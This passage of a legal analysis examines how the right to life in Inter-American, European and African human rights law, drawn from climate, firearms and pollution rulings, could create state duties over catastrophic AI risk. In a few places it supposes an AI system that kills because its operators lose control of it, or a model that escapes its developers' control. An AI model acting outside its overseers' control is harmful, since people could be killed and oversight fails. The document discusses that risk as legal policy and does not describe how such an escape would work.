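The lack of treaties is harder to overcome. The Court could take marking, record-keeping and export checks from agreements that states had already negotiated, but no treaty sets out comparable duties for AI models. The redundancy objection therefore no longer holds, but claimants also lose the easiest way to prove what a diligent state would have done. Even with treaties on arms transfers, a 2025 report by the United Nations human rights office (ACNUDH in Spanish) found gaps in companies' due diligence and in victims' access to justice.

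The biggest difference between guns and AI is the evidence of danger. Mexico could cite United Nations figures of 130,000 gun killings in the Americas in 2017. Nobody can produce a death toll for catastrophic AI risk, so a claimant would have to rely on tests, expert forecasts and smaller incidents. The export rule helps a little, because the Court told states to "anticipate the possibility" of serious harm and not to wait for proof. But officials assessing a gun shipment have decades of experience with what guns do, which officials assessing an AI system would lack.

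Because Mexico's questions were narrowed, the duties concern an illegal trade, whereas offering an AI model to customers abroad is usually lawful. A critic could say that the Court addressed only smuggling, not legal products that someone later abuses. But American gun sales are mostly legal too, and the Court placed duties on the legal end of the chain because of what happens later in it. American courts have been less willing to reason that way. Keane notes that the Supreme Court, in a case against social media companies, refused to treat mere knowledge that "some bad actors" exploit a product as aiding and abetting. An AI developer sued in the United States over a user's attack would probably rely on that ruling.

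None of this fits an AI system that kills because its operators have lost control of it. Such a death involves no trafficker or criminal buyer, only a dangerous activity that a company failed to contain, so the fireworks judgment is the closer precedent.

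## What did the 2025 climate opinion add?

In its environment opinion, the Inter-American Court said that a state's effort must be proportionate to the danger, but not how much more a state must do when the danger is extreme. In its climate opinion of May 2025, the Court did so for climate change by setting enhanced due diligence, a stricter standard of care with nine elements. By four votes to three, it also held that a peremptory norm forbids massive and irreversible damage to the environment. A peremptory norm is a rule of international law from which no state may depart, even by treaty.

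Hernández López (2025), the Court's president at the time, called the opinion a historic milestone in *Voto de la jueza Nancy Hernández López* but voted against the peremptory norm. For AI, enhanced due diligence is more useful than the peremptory norm, because most of its elements could apply to any grave danger. The argument for the peremptory norm is more ambitious, but far fewer states support it.

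### Urgency, severity and complexity

The judges of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights took their facts mainly from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, according to the court's official summary of the opinion, *Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025). They found that human activities are heating the planet at an accelerating rate, that states have contributed to this unequally, and that the effects seriously threaten humanity. They called the situation an emergency because it combines an urgent need for effective action, severe impacts, and the complexity of the necessary responses. The finding was unanimous, according to the Institute for Governance & Sustainable Development's *Inter-American Court of Human Rights Advisory Opinion on the Climate Emergency* (2025).

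On urgency, the Court recalled the IPCC's warning that holding warming to 1.5 or 2 degrees Celsius depends on large cuts in emissions this decade. On severity, it considered the harm to life, health, food and water especially grave in Latin America and the Caribbean because the region is so exposed and unequal. The responses are complex because states must simultaneously cut emissions, protect people from harm already under way and change how their economies develop.

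The Court reasoned that severe impacts and little time to avoid them call for more care than an ordinary hazard does. *Enhanced Due Diligence* (Rodrigo da Costa Sales, Verfassungsblog, 2025) explains that, under paragraph 233, the exact measures depend on the particular risks, the vulnerability of the people affected and the state of scientific knowledge. Like ordinary due diligence, the standard applies to a state's conduct and not the outcome, but it requires more of richer states and larger emitters.

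Judge Patricia Pérez Goldberg objected that the Court never said when the enhanced standard applies and when ordinary diligence is enough. She called the word "enhanced" a rhetorical element with unknown content and found the same fault in the Court's earlier case law. Her criticism is fair for future cases, because the Court defined this emergency carefully but did not say whether another danger with the same three features would also raise the standard.

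The Inter-American Court presented enhanced due diligence as a consequence of its existing case law, and it had already demanded stricter diligence in other settings, such as violence against women. A claimant could therefore argue that a graver danger requires stricter diligence whatever its source, including AI. A government would reply that the Court had a scientific finding of a climate emergency before it, and that no comparable finding exists for AI.

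### The nine elements of enhanced due diligence

The Court's list of elements in paragraph 236 is open, so a state might have to do more. The last column of this table is an assessment of how far each element depends on facts about the climate.

| Element | What a state must do | Dependence on climate facts |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Identify the risks and assess them in depth | None |
| Prevention | Take proactive and ambitious measures to avoid the worst scenarios | High, because the temperature goal defines ambition |
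| Science | Use the best available science to design and carry out measures | None |
| Human rights | Make sure that the measures do not create or worsen vulnerability | None |
| Monitoring | Keep checking the effects of the measures | None |
| Procedural rights | Strictly respect access to information, participation and justice | Low |
| Transparency | Account publicly for what it does | None |
| Companies | Regulate and supervise corporate due diligence | Low, except that emissions decide who bears the heaviest duties |
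| Cooperation | Share technology, finance and skills with other states | High |

Most of these duties would also make sense for dangers other than climate change. Several repeat the environment opinion in stronger terms. The Court had already required risk assessment and supervision, and it now asked for thorough, detailed assessments and continuous monitoring. Da Costa Sales reads the standard as a shift from checks on individual projects to a way of governing, since a state must now assess risks across the whole country and judge whether its policies work. In his reading, the assessment must show how particular places and groups are affected, not just give a general estimate.

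The duty to be ambitious is the hardest to transfer to AI. ELAW's *Emergencia climática y derechos humanos, Opinión consultiva AO 32/25* (2026), a digest by a network of environmental lawyers, reports that the Court treats the 1.5-degree goal as the minimum starting point. Each state must put its own target into binding law, with deadlines, and raise it over time. How much a state must do depends on its past and present emissions, its means and its circumstances. A judge can compare a country's target with those figures. There are no equivalent figures for AI, because governments have not agreed on a level of risk that no developer may exceed or on how to divide the effort between states. A court could require a government to set a safety target for AI, but it would struggle to say that the target was too low.

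The Court was more specific about companies, saying that states must pass laws that make businesses look for human rights and climate harms throughout their supply chains, disclose their emissions and reduce them. States must also discourage undue corporate influence over politics and regulation. In paragraph 350, the Court called for stricter duties on the largest emitters "due to the risk created by their activities", and said that states should be able to hold parent companies responsible for their subsidiaries' emissions. Independent authorities need enough technical skill to check compliance and the power to order an activity to stop.

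The Court's reasoning in paragraph 350 is not specific to climate change. By the same reasoning, a state could place its heaviest duties on the few companies that train the most capable AI models and lighter ones on firms that only use them. It could also place duties on a parent company that controls a model through a subsidiary.

The duty to cooperate would need the most adaptation for AI. The Court stressed technology transfer and finance because the countries that have contributed least to warming often suffer most from it. But giving other states a dangerous AI model could spread the danger instead of reducing it. Sharing test methods and incident warnings would fit the duty's purpose better.

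A state also must not reverse or delay measures that protect people's rights from climate change. Any step back must be exceptional, and the state must justify it with objective criteria and show that it is necessary and proportionate. By the same reasoning, a government that repealed its AI safety rules would be under pressure to explain why, although the Court confined the rule to climate and environmental policy.

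The other rule concerns evidence in national courts. The Court told judges to interpret the rules flexibly and to consider reversing the burden of proof where one side holds most of the information. It also said they should be able to presume a causal link between greenhouse gas emissions, damage to the climate and the resulting risks to people. Hernández López accepted shifting the burden case by case but rejected a general presumption, because climate change has many causes and defendants are entitled to due process. The presumption depends on decades of climate research, so it would not apply to AI, but the reasoning about unequal information would, because developers hold most of the test results and records that a victim would need.

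### What counts as the best available science

A state cannot satisfy the standard by picking any study it likes. The Court said that states should consider, among other criteria, whether the knowledge they rely on:

1. is the most up to date;
2. uses peer-reviewed methods and practices and internationally recognised scientific standards, where such standards exist;
3. has gone through rigorous review by high-quality peers or equivalent organisations before publication;
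4. states clearly its uncertainties and assumptions;
5. is open to checking and repetition, because the researchers have published their non-confidential data and models;
6. presents its sources accurately and leaves out no relevant data or literature;
7. draws its conclusions accurately from the data.

Climate research easily meets these criteria, and the Court named the IPCC's reports as authoritative. Da Costa Sales suggests that official denial of climate science could itself violate human rights, an inference from the duty to use the best science. This inference is persuasive when a government bases its policy on claims it knows to be false, but less so when a politician only voices them.

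None of the seven criteria mentions the climate, so they could apply to AI, but they would conflict with each other. AI models change within months and peer review can take longer, so the most carefully reviewed study may describe a model no longer in use. Much of the evidence about the newest models also comes from the companies that built them, which keep some of their data confidential. The Court partly allowed for both problems by asking for recognised standards only "where such standards exist" and for publication only of non-confidential data.

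The criterion on uncertainty helps a claimant because research can count as the best available science without predicting a disaster with certainty. A study that gives a wide range of possible outcomes, and explains why the range is wide, satisfies the criterion better than one that gives a confident figure without stating its assumptions.

No institution on AI has the IPCC's standing. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, and the Court relied on its reports partly because states widely recognise them. The nearest equivalent is the International AI Safety Report, which independent experts first published in January 2025 with the backing of about 30 governments. It records wide disagreement about how likely people are to lose control of AI systems. A judge could use it to show that states know of the danger, but not that scientists agree on its size.

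### The argument for a peremptory norm

International law has few peremptory norms, also called *jus cogens*. The prohibitions of genocide, slavery and torture are standard examples. A treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void, and a state cannot escape the norm by objecting to it. The Inter-American Court was the first international court to recognise a peremptory norm against irreversible damage to the climate and the environment, as the lawyer Markus Gehring points out in Columbia Law School's *Jus Cogens and the Climate Crisis* (2025).

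The Court's argument, in paragraphs 287 to 294, has four steps:

1. All human rights presuppose a planet on which people can live, and some human conduct could damage it irreversibly.
2. Peremptory norms already protect some of those rights.
3. Under the principle of effectiveness, judges must interpret rights so that they achieve their purpose.
4. The ban on destroying what those rights presuppose must therefore be peremptory as well.

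The Court also argued that if international law did not categorically forbid such conduct, it would undermine the conditions on which its existing peremptory rules depend. It added that nothing else could serve this norm's purpose, that the values behind the norm are universal, and that it is compatible with existing law.

The norm covers damage on a planetary scale, not ordinary pollution. In a joint concurring opinion, Judges Rodrigo Mudrovitsch, Eduardo Ferrer Mac-Gregor and Ricardo Pérez Manrique list the conduct the Court had in mind, including large-scale clearing of primary forest, extensive destruction of biodiversity, lasting contamination of vital resources, large-scale radioactive contamination, and irreversible changes to natural cycles such as those of carbon and nitrogen. In its formal conclusion, the Court described the norm as forbidding conduct that "may" irreversibly upset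 the balance of the ecosystem, which suggests that a serious risk is enough. Elsewhere it wrote of "causing" massive damage, and it did not explain the difference. A state accused before any damage had occurred would raise this point.

The majority on this point consisted of Judge Verónica Gómez and the three judges who had already argued for the norm in a joint opinion in the La Oroya smelter case in November 2023. In that case, the Court as a whole called only for states to recognise the norm progressively. Judges Hernández López, Pérez Goldberg and Humberto Sierra Porto dissented on this point. Pérez Goldberg asked what had changed in about a year and a half, and found no new evidence in the opinion to explain the change.

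The first step is the strongest, because nobody can enjoy any right on an uninhabitable planet. The second is true but does not fully support the Court's conclusion. The International Law Commission's 2022 list of examples includes prohibitions such as those on torture and genocide, but not a general right to life. A state can obey the ban on torture even while the environment collapses, and a collapse would mainly prevent people from enjoying rights that are not on the list.

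Most of the disagreement is about the principle of effectiveness. Pérez Goldberg accepts that it helps judges interpret a right but denies that it can create a new hierarchy of rules. Rights also presuppose food, public order and the absence of a devastating war. If everything that peremptory rights presuppose became peremptory too, the category would lose its limits. The Court's best answer is that a country that loses its harvest can import food, but nothing can replace a habitable planet. That narrows the argument, but it is a reason why the rule ought to be peremptory, not evidence that states have made it so.

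Hernández López also argued that environmental law balances interests and tolerates some harm, whereas nobody may balance torture against other goals. This is a good objection to making all environmental law peremptory. It is weaker against a norm limited to massive and irreversible damage, since a state can balance interests below that threshold and still face an absolute ban above it.

### What states have accepted

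Article 53 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a peremptory norm as one "accepted and recognised by the international community of States as a whole" as a rule that allows no exceptions. According to the International Law Commission, this requires a very large and representative majority of states to accept both that the rule is binding and that no state may opt out of it.

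The joint concurring opinion tries to meet the test through custom, the unwritten law that arises from what states do and believe they must do. It cites environmental treaties, national constitutions, the nearly universal support for the Paris Agreement on climate change, and a July 2022 United Nations General Assembly resolution recognising a human right to a healthy environment. This is solid evidence that states accept duties to protect the environment, but it does little to show whether they accept a rule without exceptions. As Hernández López observed, the Paris Agreement leaves states wide discretion, with voluntary commitments and flexible clauses.

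Gehring defends the Court's conclusion but concedes that the Court did not follow the Commission's method. He suggests reading the requirement of acceptance more flexibly when human life is at stake. He also notes that governments from several regions, including Burkina Faso, Kiribati, Panama, Ghana and Vanuatu, argued for a peremptory norm or raised the possibility before the International Court of Justice (ICJ). But nearly a hundred states took part in those hearings, and he reports that several denied that climate rules have this status, so the support he cites falls far short of a very large majority.

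The ICJ gave its advisory opinion on climate change on 23 July 2025, twenty days after the Inter-American Court published its own. The ICJ described environmental protection as a precondition for enjoying human rights, which is close to the first step of the Inter-American argument. It also held that states must exercise stringent due diligence and that they owe their duties to protect the climate system to all states (*erga omnes*), so any state may object to a breach. It did not find any of these duties peremptory.

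Hernández López, who issued her separate opinion after the ICJ had ruled, favoured the same solution. Peremptory norms are only some of the duties owed to all states (*erga omnes*). She argued that the *erga omnes* category would already justify closer judicial scrutiny of cross-border harm, without claiming that states had agreed to a peremptory norm when they had not. The ICJ did not reject the Inter-American norm, but a lawyer outside the Americas who relied on it would have little other authority to cite.

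### Other threats to human survival

The Court's argument does not depend on what causes the catastrophe. Rights presuppose living people as much as they presuppose a habitable planet, so the same reasoning would seem to cover a threat to kill most of humanity, whether from an engineered disease, a nuclear war or an AI system.

The norm is worded more narrowly. It protects the balance of the common ecosystem, and a catastrophe could kill billions without upsetting that balance. Large-scale radioactive contamination is on the Court's list, so some nuclear disasters would count. An AI system would come under the norm if its use or failure led to damage of a listed kind, for example through an attack on nuclear plants. The norm would probably not cover a pandemic caused by a pathogen that someone designed with an AI model's help.

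The Court also relied on agreement among states, saying in paragraph 288 that scientific progress had allowed them to reach consensus on existential risks and identify the specific conduct that causes those risks. Critics may doubt the consensus on climate, but states have negotiated about it for more than thirty years. They have not drawn up a list of forbidden conduct for AI or agreed on how an AI catastrophe would happen.

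A general norm on human survival would be far from current state practice on nuclear weapons. In 1996 the ICJ recognised that these weapons could destroy civilisation and the planet's entire ecosystem, but it could not conclude whether using them would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's own survival was at stake. Several governments still base their defence on the threat of using them. If the survival of humanity were enough to create a peremptory norm, the norm would most obviously prohibit that threat, and the states that make it do not accept such a norm.

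A claimant in an AI case would therefore gain little from the peremptory norm. The argument behind it supports the modest point that the right to life loses its value if states may put the conditions for all life at risk. A court could use that point to demand greater care without ruling on peremptory norms.

### What the European Court requires

The European Court of Human Rights ruled on climate change a year earlier, in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (April 2024). An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women and four of its members complained that Switzerland was doing too little to protect them from heatwaves. The Court found, by sixteen votes to one, that Switzerland had violated Article 8, on private and family life. Switzerland had missed its own emissions target for 2020 and had not set a national carbon budget, the total a country may still emit.

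The European Court held that a state must set a timetable and intermediate targets for reaching carbon neutrality, show whether it is meeting the targets, update them in line with the best available evidence, and act in good time. The state must also give the public the relevant information and take people's views into account. These duties overlap with much of the Inter-American list. The Court gave states little discretion over the goal but much more over how to reach it, and it ordered no specific measures.

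The judgment is less useful on the right to life, because the Court decided the case under Article 8 alone and found it unnecessary to examine Article 2, though it said that the principles under the two articles are largely similar. The four women lost because they could not show that climate change affected them intensely enough, or that they had a pressing need for individual protection. The association could sue on behalf of its members, but the Court justified that rule by the special features of climate change, so campaigners against AI risk could not assume that it would help them.

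*Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* concerned licences Norway granted in 2016 for oil exploration in the Barents Sea. Two environmental organisations and six young people complained that the government had not first assessed the emissions from burning the oil, much of which would be burned abroad. The European Court's October 2025 judgment cited the Inter-American climate opinion and set out what such an assessment requires. The state must carry it out in good faith, using the best available science. It must calculate the expected emissions, including those from burning the fuel, and check whether the project is compatible with its climate duties. It must also consult the public while all options are still open.

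Norway still won unanimously. The Court accepted that Norway could postpone the full assessment from the licensing stage until a company seeks approval to develop a field, provided the assessment came before extraction. The Inter-American Court's general rule is stricter on timing because it requires the assessment to be complete before work starts.

If the same difference carried over to AI, a European government could perhaps let a company train a model first and assess the danger before release, while a government in the Americas would have to require the assessment before training began. The European assessment would come too late if thieves stole the model or the company's own staff lost control of it before release.

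## What does the right to life require under the African Charter?

The Inter-American climate opinion made the right to life more demanding when a danger is extreme. Ten years earlier, the African Commission had widened the right in a different way, to cover a dignified life. General Comment 3, which sets out this idea, is short and general, so two rulings on pollution, in Nigeria and Côte d'Ivoire, show more clearly what a government has to do.

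### A dignified life

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights justified its broad reading of the right to life in paragraph 3. The Charter protects dignity, economic and social rights and the rights of whole peoples, and the Commission inferred that the Charter's aim is a better life for everyone. It also appealed to a value shared by many African communities, that the worth of one life depends on the worth of others.

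Governments must therefore take preventive steps to protect the natural environment, and organise humanitarian responses to natural disasters, famines, outbreaks of disease "or other emergencies" (paragraph 41). They must also address slower causes of death, and the Commission gives the example of preventable deaths in pregnancy and childbirth (paragraph 42). States should build working health systems and repeal discriminatory laws that keep people from getting care.

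An AI disaster would most obviously come under "other emergencies", but the Commission wrote of preventive steps only for the environment, and of humanitarian responses to everything else on the list. Read strictly, the sentence obliges a state to help the victims of an epidemic that someone started with an AI model's help, but not to prevent the epidemic.

Two other parts of paragraph 41 fill much of that gap. The list is not exhaustive, and the paragraph begins with a general duty to protect people from real and immediate risks that other people create by acting or failing to act. The Commission added that where nobody intended the harm, the state's measures may have to go beyond criminal justice. Paragraph 41 could therefore cover a company that loses control of an AI system as well as a user who attacks people with one, provided the risk is immediate enough.

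The Commission was less consistent about economic and social rights. In paragraph 6 it said that a dignified life requires the realisation of every right in the Charter, including peoples' rights and particularly the right to peace. Taken literally, that would turn every breach of the Charter into a breach of the right to life. In paragraph 43 it said only that violations of economic and social rights may "in certain circumstances" also violate the right to life. This version is easier to apply. A claimant could rely on paragraph 43 if an attack using an AI system shut down hospitals and water pumps for weeks, but would still have to explain how the state's failure put lives at risk.

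The Commission said it was setting no new standards (paragraph 1). This matters because, if the duties were already in Article 4, governments accepted them when they ratified the Charter and cannot object that the Commission invented them later. The argument is convincing for health and the environment, which have their own articles in the Charter, but less so for "other emergencies", which no article mentions.

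In paragraph 5 the African Commission also called the right not to be arbitrarily deprived of life a peremptory norm, although the International Law Commission's list of such norms does not include it. Even if the African Commission is correct, its statement covers only arbitrary killing, not the duty to protect people from companies or accidents.

Its rules on accountability are firmer. A state that fails to investigate a suspicious death openly and thoroughly violates Article 4 by that failure alone (paragraph 15). National security and state secrecy never excuse a failure to hold people accountable for an arbitrary killing (paragraph 20). A state also bears heavier responsibility when its authorities have overlooked a visible pattern of killings (paragraph 39). The Commission had mob justice and violence against women in mind, but a claimant could make the same argument about a run of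 similar AI incidents that officials had ignored.

### Oil in Ogoniland

The Ogoni are a people of the Niger Delta, where Nigeria produces most of its oil. In March 1996 two organisations, one Nigerian and one American, complained on their behalf to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. The Commission decided the case, *Social and Economic Rights Action Center (SERAC)*, in October 2001.

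The state oil company held the majority share in a consortium with Shell's Nigerian subsidiary. According to the complaint, the consortium dumped toxic waste into local waterways and neglected its equipment, causing oil spills near villages. People suffered skin infections, stomach and breathing illnesses and a higher risk of cancer. The military government did not monitor the companies or make them follow the industry's standard safety measures. It did not require studies of the danger, and it refused to let independent scientists into the area to do their own.

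When the Ogoni protested, the security forces attacked and burned their villages and left thousands of people homeless. The task force in charge called for "ruthless military operations" in a memo, and its commander described on video how troops had shot unarmed villagers from behind as they ran. The Commission did not say how many people died.

Nigeria never contested any of this. The military government did not answer the Commission, and the civilian government that replaced it conceded in 2000 that oil companies had committed "a lot of atrocities" and were still doing so. The Commission therefore accepted the complaint's account as true. Its own delegation had also seen the environmental damage in March 1997. The decision is good authority on what the Charter requires, but it gives little guidance on how a claimant can prove a disputed danger.

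The Commission held that every right creates at least four layers of duty:

- to respect the right, by not interfering with it;
- to protect people from others, through laws and effective remedies;
- to promote the right, for instance by raising awareness, so that people can exercise it;
- to fulfil it, by working towards its realisation and sometimes by providing basic needs such as food directly.

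The Commission cited *Velásquez* and a European judgment to explain the duty to protect. It found that Nigeria had given the oil companies a "green light" to devastate the Ogonis' well-being, and that this fell short of the minimum conduct expected of a government.

The Commission made that finding under Article 21, on peoples' control of their natural resources. Its one paragraph on the right to life combines the killings by soldiers with pollution that had made life in Ogoniland "a nightmare". The killings alone would have violated Article 4, so the decision is weak authority for the claim that a state violates the right to life just by failing to control a company.

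The African Charter is stronger on what a state must do before an industrial project begins. Under Articles 16 (health) and 24 (environment), a government must require and publish studies of the environmental and social impact before any major industrial development. It must order or at least permit independent scientific monitoring, inform the communities exposed to hazardous activities, and give people a meaningful chance to be heard. The Inter-American Court did not extend its own rule on impact assessments to all risky projects until 2017. Because the African rule applies to "any major industrial development" and covers social effects, it would be easier to apply to a large AI project than a rule limited to environmental damage.

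The Commission appealed to Nigeria to stop the attacks, prosecute those responsible, compensate the victims, clean up the land and rivers, and have independent bodies oversee the oil industry. These were recommendations, because the Commission's decisions are not binding like a court judgment. Smis and Bello, who studied the decision's implementation nearly two decades later, recall that Nigeria was generally expected to comply after its return to democracy. But Auffret O'Neil, Boutier and Maganaris (2026), in *Greening Human Rights in Africa*, call the result "recognition without repair". In 2011 the United Nations Environment Programme found that people in one Ogoni community were drinking well water with more than 900 times the recommended limit of benzene, which causes cancer.

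### Toxic waste in Abidjan

On 19 August 2006 the *Probo Koala*, a cargo ship chartered by the oil trader Trafigura, docked in Abidjan, the largest city in Côte d'Ivoire. It carried 528 cubic metres of highly toxic waste. Tommy, a company that existed only to dispose of this waste, got the job, and the waste ended up at several sites in and around the city that could not treat chemicals. Thousands of people went to health centres that day with headaches, vomiting, rashes and nosebleeds.

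The authorities counted about 100,000 victims and 17 deaths. The death count included only people who died immediately, and nobody counted later deaths.

Prosecutors charged three Trafigura executives. In February 2007 the company's subsidiaries agreed to pay the state 95 billion CFA francs, about €145 million, in compensation and clean-up costs. In return the state gave up all present and future claims, and the executives left custody the next day. An Ivorian court later convicted the head of Tommy and an employee of an intermediary firm but acquitted the state officials. More than 16,000 people joined the main civil claim, but the courts compensated at most seven.

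Three human rights organisations then brought a case before the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, which it decided in *Ligue Ivoirienne des Droits de l'Homme (LIDHO) and Others* (2023). They did not need to be victims or to have the victims' written authority, because the Court lets such organisations sue in the public interest. Côte d'Ivoire disputed the Court's power to hear the case but did not answer the allegations about the right to life.

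The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights found by ten votes to one that the state had violated the right to life. The authorities knew that the ship carried industrial chemical waste and still let it unload, although the Bamako Convention, an African treaty, bans the import of hazardous waste. They did not check that Tommy had the skills and equipment for the job, or that it did the work safely. Afterwards they did too little to limit the harm.

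By the same reasoning, a government that relied on a company's safety plan for a dangerous AI system would have to check that the people responsible for the plan could carry it out. However, the Court relied heavily on the import ban, which has no counterpart for AI.

In paragraph 141 the African Court held that the dumping had violated the right to life of everyone exposed to the waste, not only those who died. The Inter-American Court was more cautious in La Oroya, where it found a violation only for two residents who had died. The European Court had made the same distinction in the Maltese asbestos case, but it has since moved closer to the African Court's position. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (January 2025), which concerned the illegal dumping and burning of toxic waste in Campania, it found that Italy had violated the right to life of living residents exposed to the pollution,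 without requiring proof that the pollution had made them ill. The African Court gave little reasoning for its rule, so a government could question how much exposure is needed. If the rule stands, survivors of an AI disaster could rely on Article 4 as well.

This table compares the two cases using the four layers of duty, which the Court also applied. Neither body sorted the facts by layer, so the assignments are an interpretation.

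| Duty | Ogoniland | Abidjan |
|---|---|---|
| Respect | Troops killed villagers and burned homes | The state authorised a banned import |
| Protect | Nobody monitored the oil companies | Nobody checked the waste contractor |
| Promote | The government withheld information about the dangers | The public never learned exactly what the waste contained |
| Fulfil | The government destroyed food sources and left people hungry | Medical care and clean-up fell short |

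Under the separate right to information, the Court said states should investigate the possible effects of hazardous substances throughout their life cycle and give the public the results. It took this from a United Nations expert's report on toxic waste. If the duty applied to AI, a government would have to look for dangers and could not simply say that it knew of none.

### Who answers for the company?

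Trafigura was not a defendant, because only states can be sued before the Court. The Court said companies also have a responsibility to respect human rights, citing the non-binding United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. But it placed the main responsibility on Côte d'Ivoire.

Judge Tchikaya, the only dissenter, thought the majority let Trafigura off too lightly (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Blaise Tchikaya*, 2023). The company had tried to unload the waste in Malta, Italy, Gibraltar, the Netherlands and Nigeria, and had turned down a Dutch offer to treat it safely for the equivalent of 620,000 US dollars. Tchikaya also argued that harm on a state's territory does not prove that the state caused it, and that the majority had not shown what the Ivorian authorities did wrong.

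He is right that the majority gave few details of how officials chose and approved Tommy. His objection is weaker on what the state knew, because the majority took that from Côte d'Ivoire's own written response. Under the duty to protect, a claimant need only show that officials failed to take reasonable steps against the harm, not that they caused it.

The Charter might one day support direct duties for companies. Unlike the European Convention, it has a chapter on the duties of individuals, and the Commission has said the case for placing such duties on companies is even stronger than for individuals. The Court did not adopt that argument, so an AI developer would have to answer for its conduct in national courts.

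The Court did insist that national courts be open to such claims. It held that the settlement with Trafigura had created a "regime of impunity" and violated the right to an effective remedy. It ordered Côte d'Ivoire to:

- reopen the criminal investigation;
- set up a compensation fund with the Trafigura money, adding its own funds if necessary;
- make companies legally responsible for their handling of toxic waste;
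- count the victims and provide medical and psychological care;
- station environment officials at its ports with the power to monitor waste.

It refused to order a public apology, on the ground that the judgment was enough.

The Inter-American Court's firearms opinion left open whether a state may shield companies from victims' claims, and the African Court's ruling on the settlement is relevant to that question. The ruling concerned a deal made after a disaster, and a court could treat a law passed in advance differently. But the African Court objected to the settlement's effect on victims, and a law granting AI developers immunity from civil claims could have the same effect.

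### Rights that belong to peoples

The Charter gives some rights to peoples as well as to individuals, including the rights to development (Article 22), to peace and security (Article 23) and to "a general satisfactory environment favourable to their development" (Article 24). The European Convention contains none of these. Auffret O'Neil and colleagues point out that Europeans harmed by pollution have to rely on the rights to life or to private and family life. The four Swiss women in *KlimaSeniorinnen* lost because none of them was affected intensely enough. Under Article 24, the claim can belong to the whole community.

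Article 24 states the right to a healthy environment outright, so African judges need not infer it from a general article on social rights, as the Inter-American Court did. Someone could also argue that its wording, "general satisfactory environment", covers people's surroundings as a whole and not just nature. But both African rulings concerned pollution of land, air or water, so a claim that AI had made society unsafe would go beyond any decided case.

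The right to development, in Article 22, mainly supports claims about procedure. In the Endorois case, published in 2010, the Commission found that Kenya had violated this right when it moved an indigenous community off its land to make a game reserve. Kenya had not properly consulted the Endorois or given them a fair share of the benefits. A people facing a risky AI project could likewise demand proper consultation. But a government could also rely on Article 22 to defend AI, arguing that its people need the technology to develop.

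Article 23, the right to peace, would suit a catastrophic threat better, and the Commission has linked it with the right to life. But the Commission has applied it to military action. In 2003 the Commission found that Burundi, Rwanda and Uganda had violated Article 23 by occupying parts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Nobody has used the article successfully against a government for failing to control a dangerous industry.

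The Charter does not define a "people". The Ogoni and the Endorois were easy to identify, but the victims of a global AI disaster would be hard to describe as one people. A claimant would probably have to name the population of a particular country.

### What the African bodies are still deciding

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights is preparing a general comment on Article 24. According to Natural Justice, an environmental law organisation, the Commission gave the task to its working group on extractive industries and the environment in May 2025. The Commission asked for contributions to a draft outline on 21 May 2026 (*Call for submissions of substantive input for developing the content*, 2026) and later moved the deadline to 20 July. *Submission to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights* (Waheedi, Hefti and Ibrahim, 2026) addresses the article as a source of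 a right to a healthy climate.

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights' *Resolution on Access to Information and the Right to a Healthy Environment* (2026) reaffirmed that states must guarantee access to information held by private bodies where it may help someone protect any right. If the general comment applied that principle to dangerous industries, it would strengthen the case for requiring AI developers to disclose their safety tests.

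The African Court's first opinion on climate change is due in 2027. The Pan African Lawyers Union and the African Climate Platform requested it in May 2025, Human Rights Watch reports. By November 2026 about 117 organisations and states had made submissions, according to allAfrica's *Le continent a-t-i un droit aux réparations climatiques ?* (2026). The Court was considering holding hearings in each region of the continent, which it has never done. Many participants hope for the opinion before the United Nations climate conference in Ethiopia in November 2027.

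Alfred Brownell, the Liberian lawyer behind the request, wants the Court to be specific about reparations, which could include technology transfers and debt cancellation as well as money. Researchers at the Mandela Institute in South Africa have asked it to go further on prevention. They argue in allAfrica's *Africa's Climate Crisis Is a Legal Crisis Too* that peoples cannot enjoy the rights to development and peace without a stable climate, so states have a duty to prevent serious damage to it. If the Court agreed, lawyers could make the same argument about other worldwide dangers, including AI, but they would first need evidence as solid as climate science.

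The request also shows how a question about AI could reach the African Court without any government's support. An African organisation recognised by the African Union can ask for an opinion itself. The Court applies the recognition requirement strictly, and in 2017 it turned down a request from a Nigerian group that had observer status with the Commission but was not recognised by the Union.

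## How near and how certain must the danger be?

A state's duty to protect life does not cover every preventable death. Human rights bodies limit it partly by asking how near the danger was and how much the authorities knew about it. In General Comment 3, the African Commission refers to risks that are real and immediate. The Inter-American Court applies almost the same test, but in its environment opinion it also tells states to act against some dangers that scientists have not confirmed. Experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, so a claimant would much rather rely on the rule about unconfirmed dangers.

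### The real and immediate risk test

The test comes from the European Court's judgment in *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998). A London schoolteacher became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, and in March 1988 shot Ahmet and his father, killing the father. The family said the police had ignored a series of warnings. The Court held that a state violates Article 2 if the authorities knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person from someone else's crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures within their powers to avoid it. The family's Article 2 claim failed because the Court found no point at which the police should have known that the Osmans' lives were in danger. The Inter-American Court later adopted the judgment's limit on placing impossible or disproportionate burdens on the state.

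A risk can be "immediate" even if people are not about to die. In *Öneryıldız*, almost two years passed between the experts' warning about the Istanbul rubbish tip and the explosion, yet the European Court found that the authorities had known of a real and immediate risk to the people living there. The danger was present throughout, although nobody could say when the gas would ignite.

A risk can be "real" without being probable. In 2012 the United Kingdom's Supreme Court applied the test to a hospital that had let a suicidal patient go home. Experts put the chance of suicide at between 5 and 20 per cent over the next few days, and the judges held that this was enough. No human rights court has set a minimum percentage.

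The Inter-American Court of Human Rights adopted the test in 2006, in a case about a paramilitary massacre in the Colombian village of Pueblo Bello. Paragraph 120 of the Court's environment opinion repeats the test, which requires that the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and imminent danger" to a specific person or group and failed to take reasonable steps. The opinion adds that there must be a causal link between significant environmental damage and the effect on people's lives or health.

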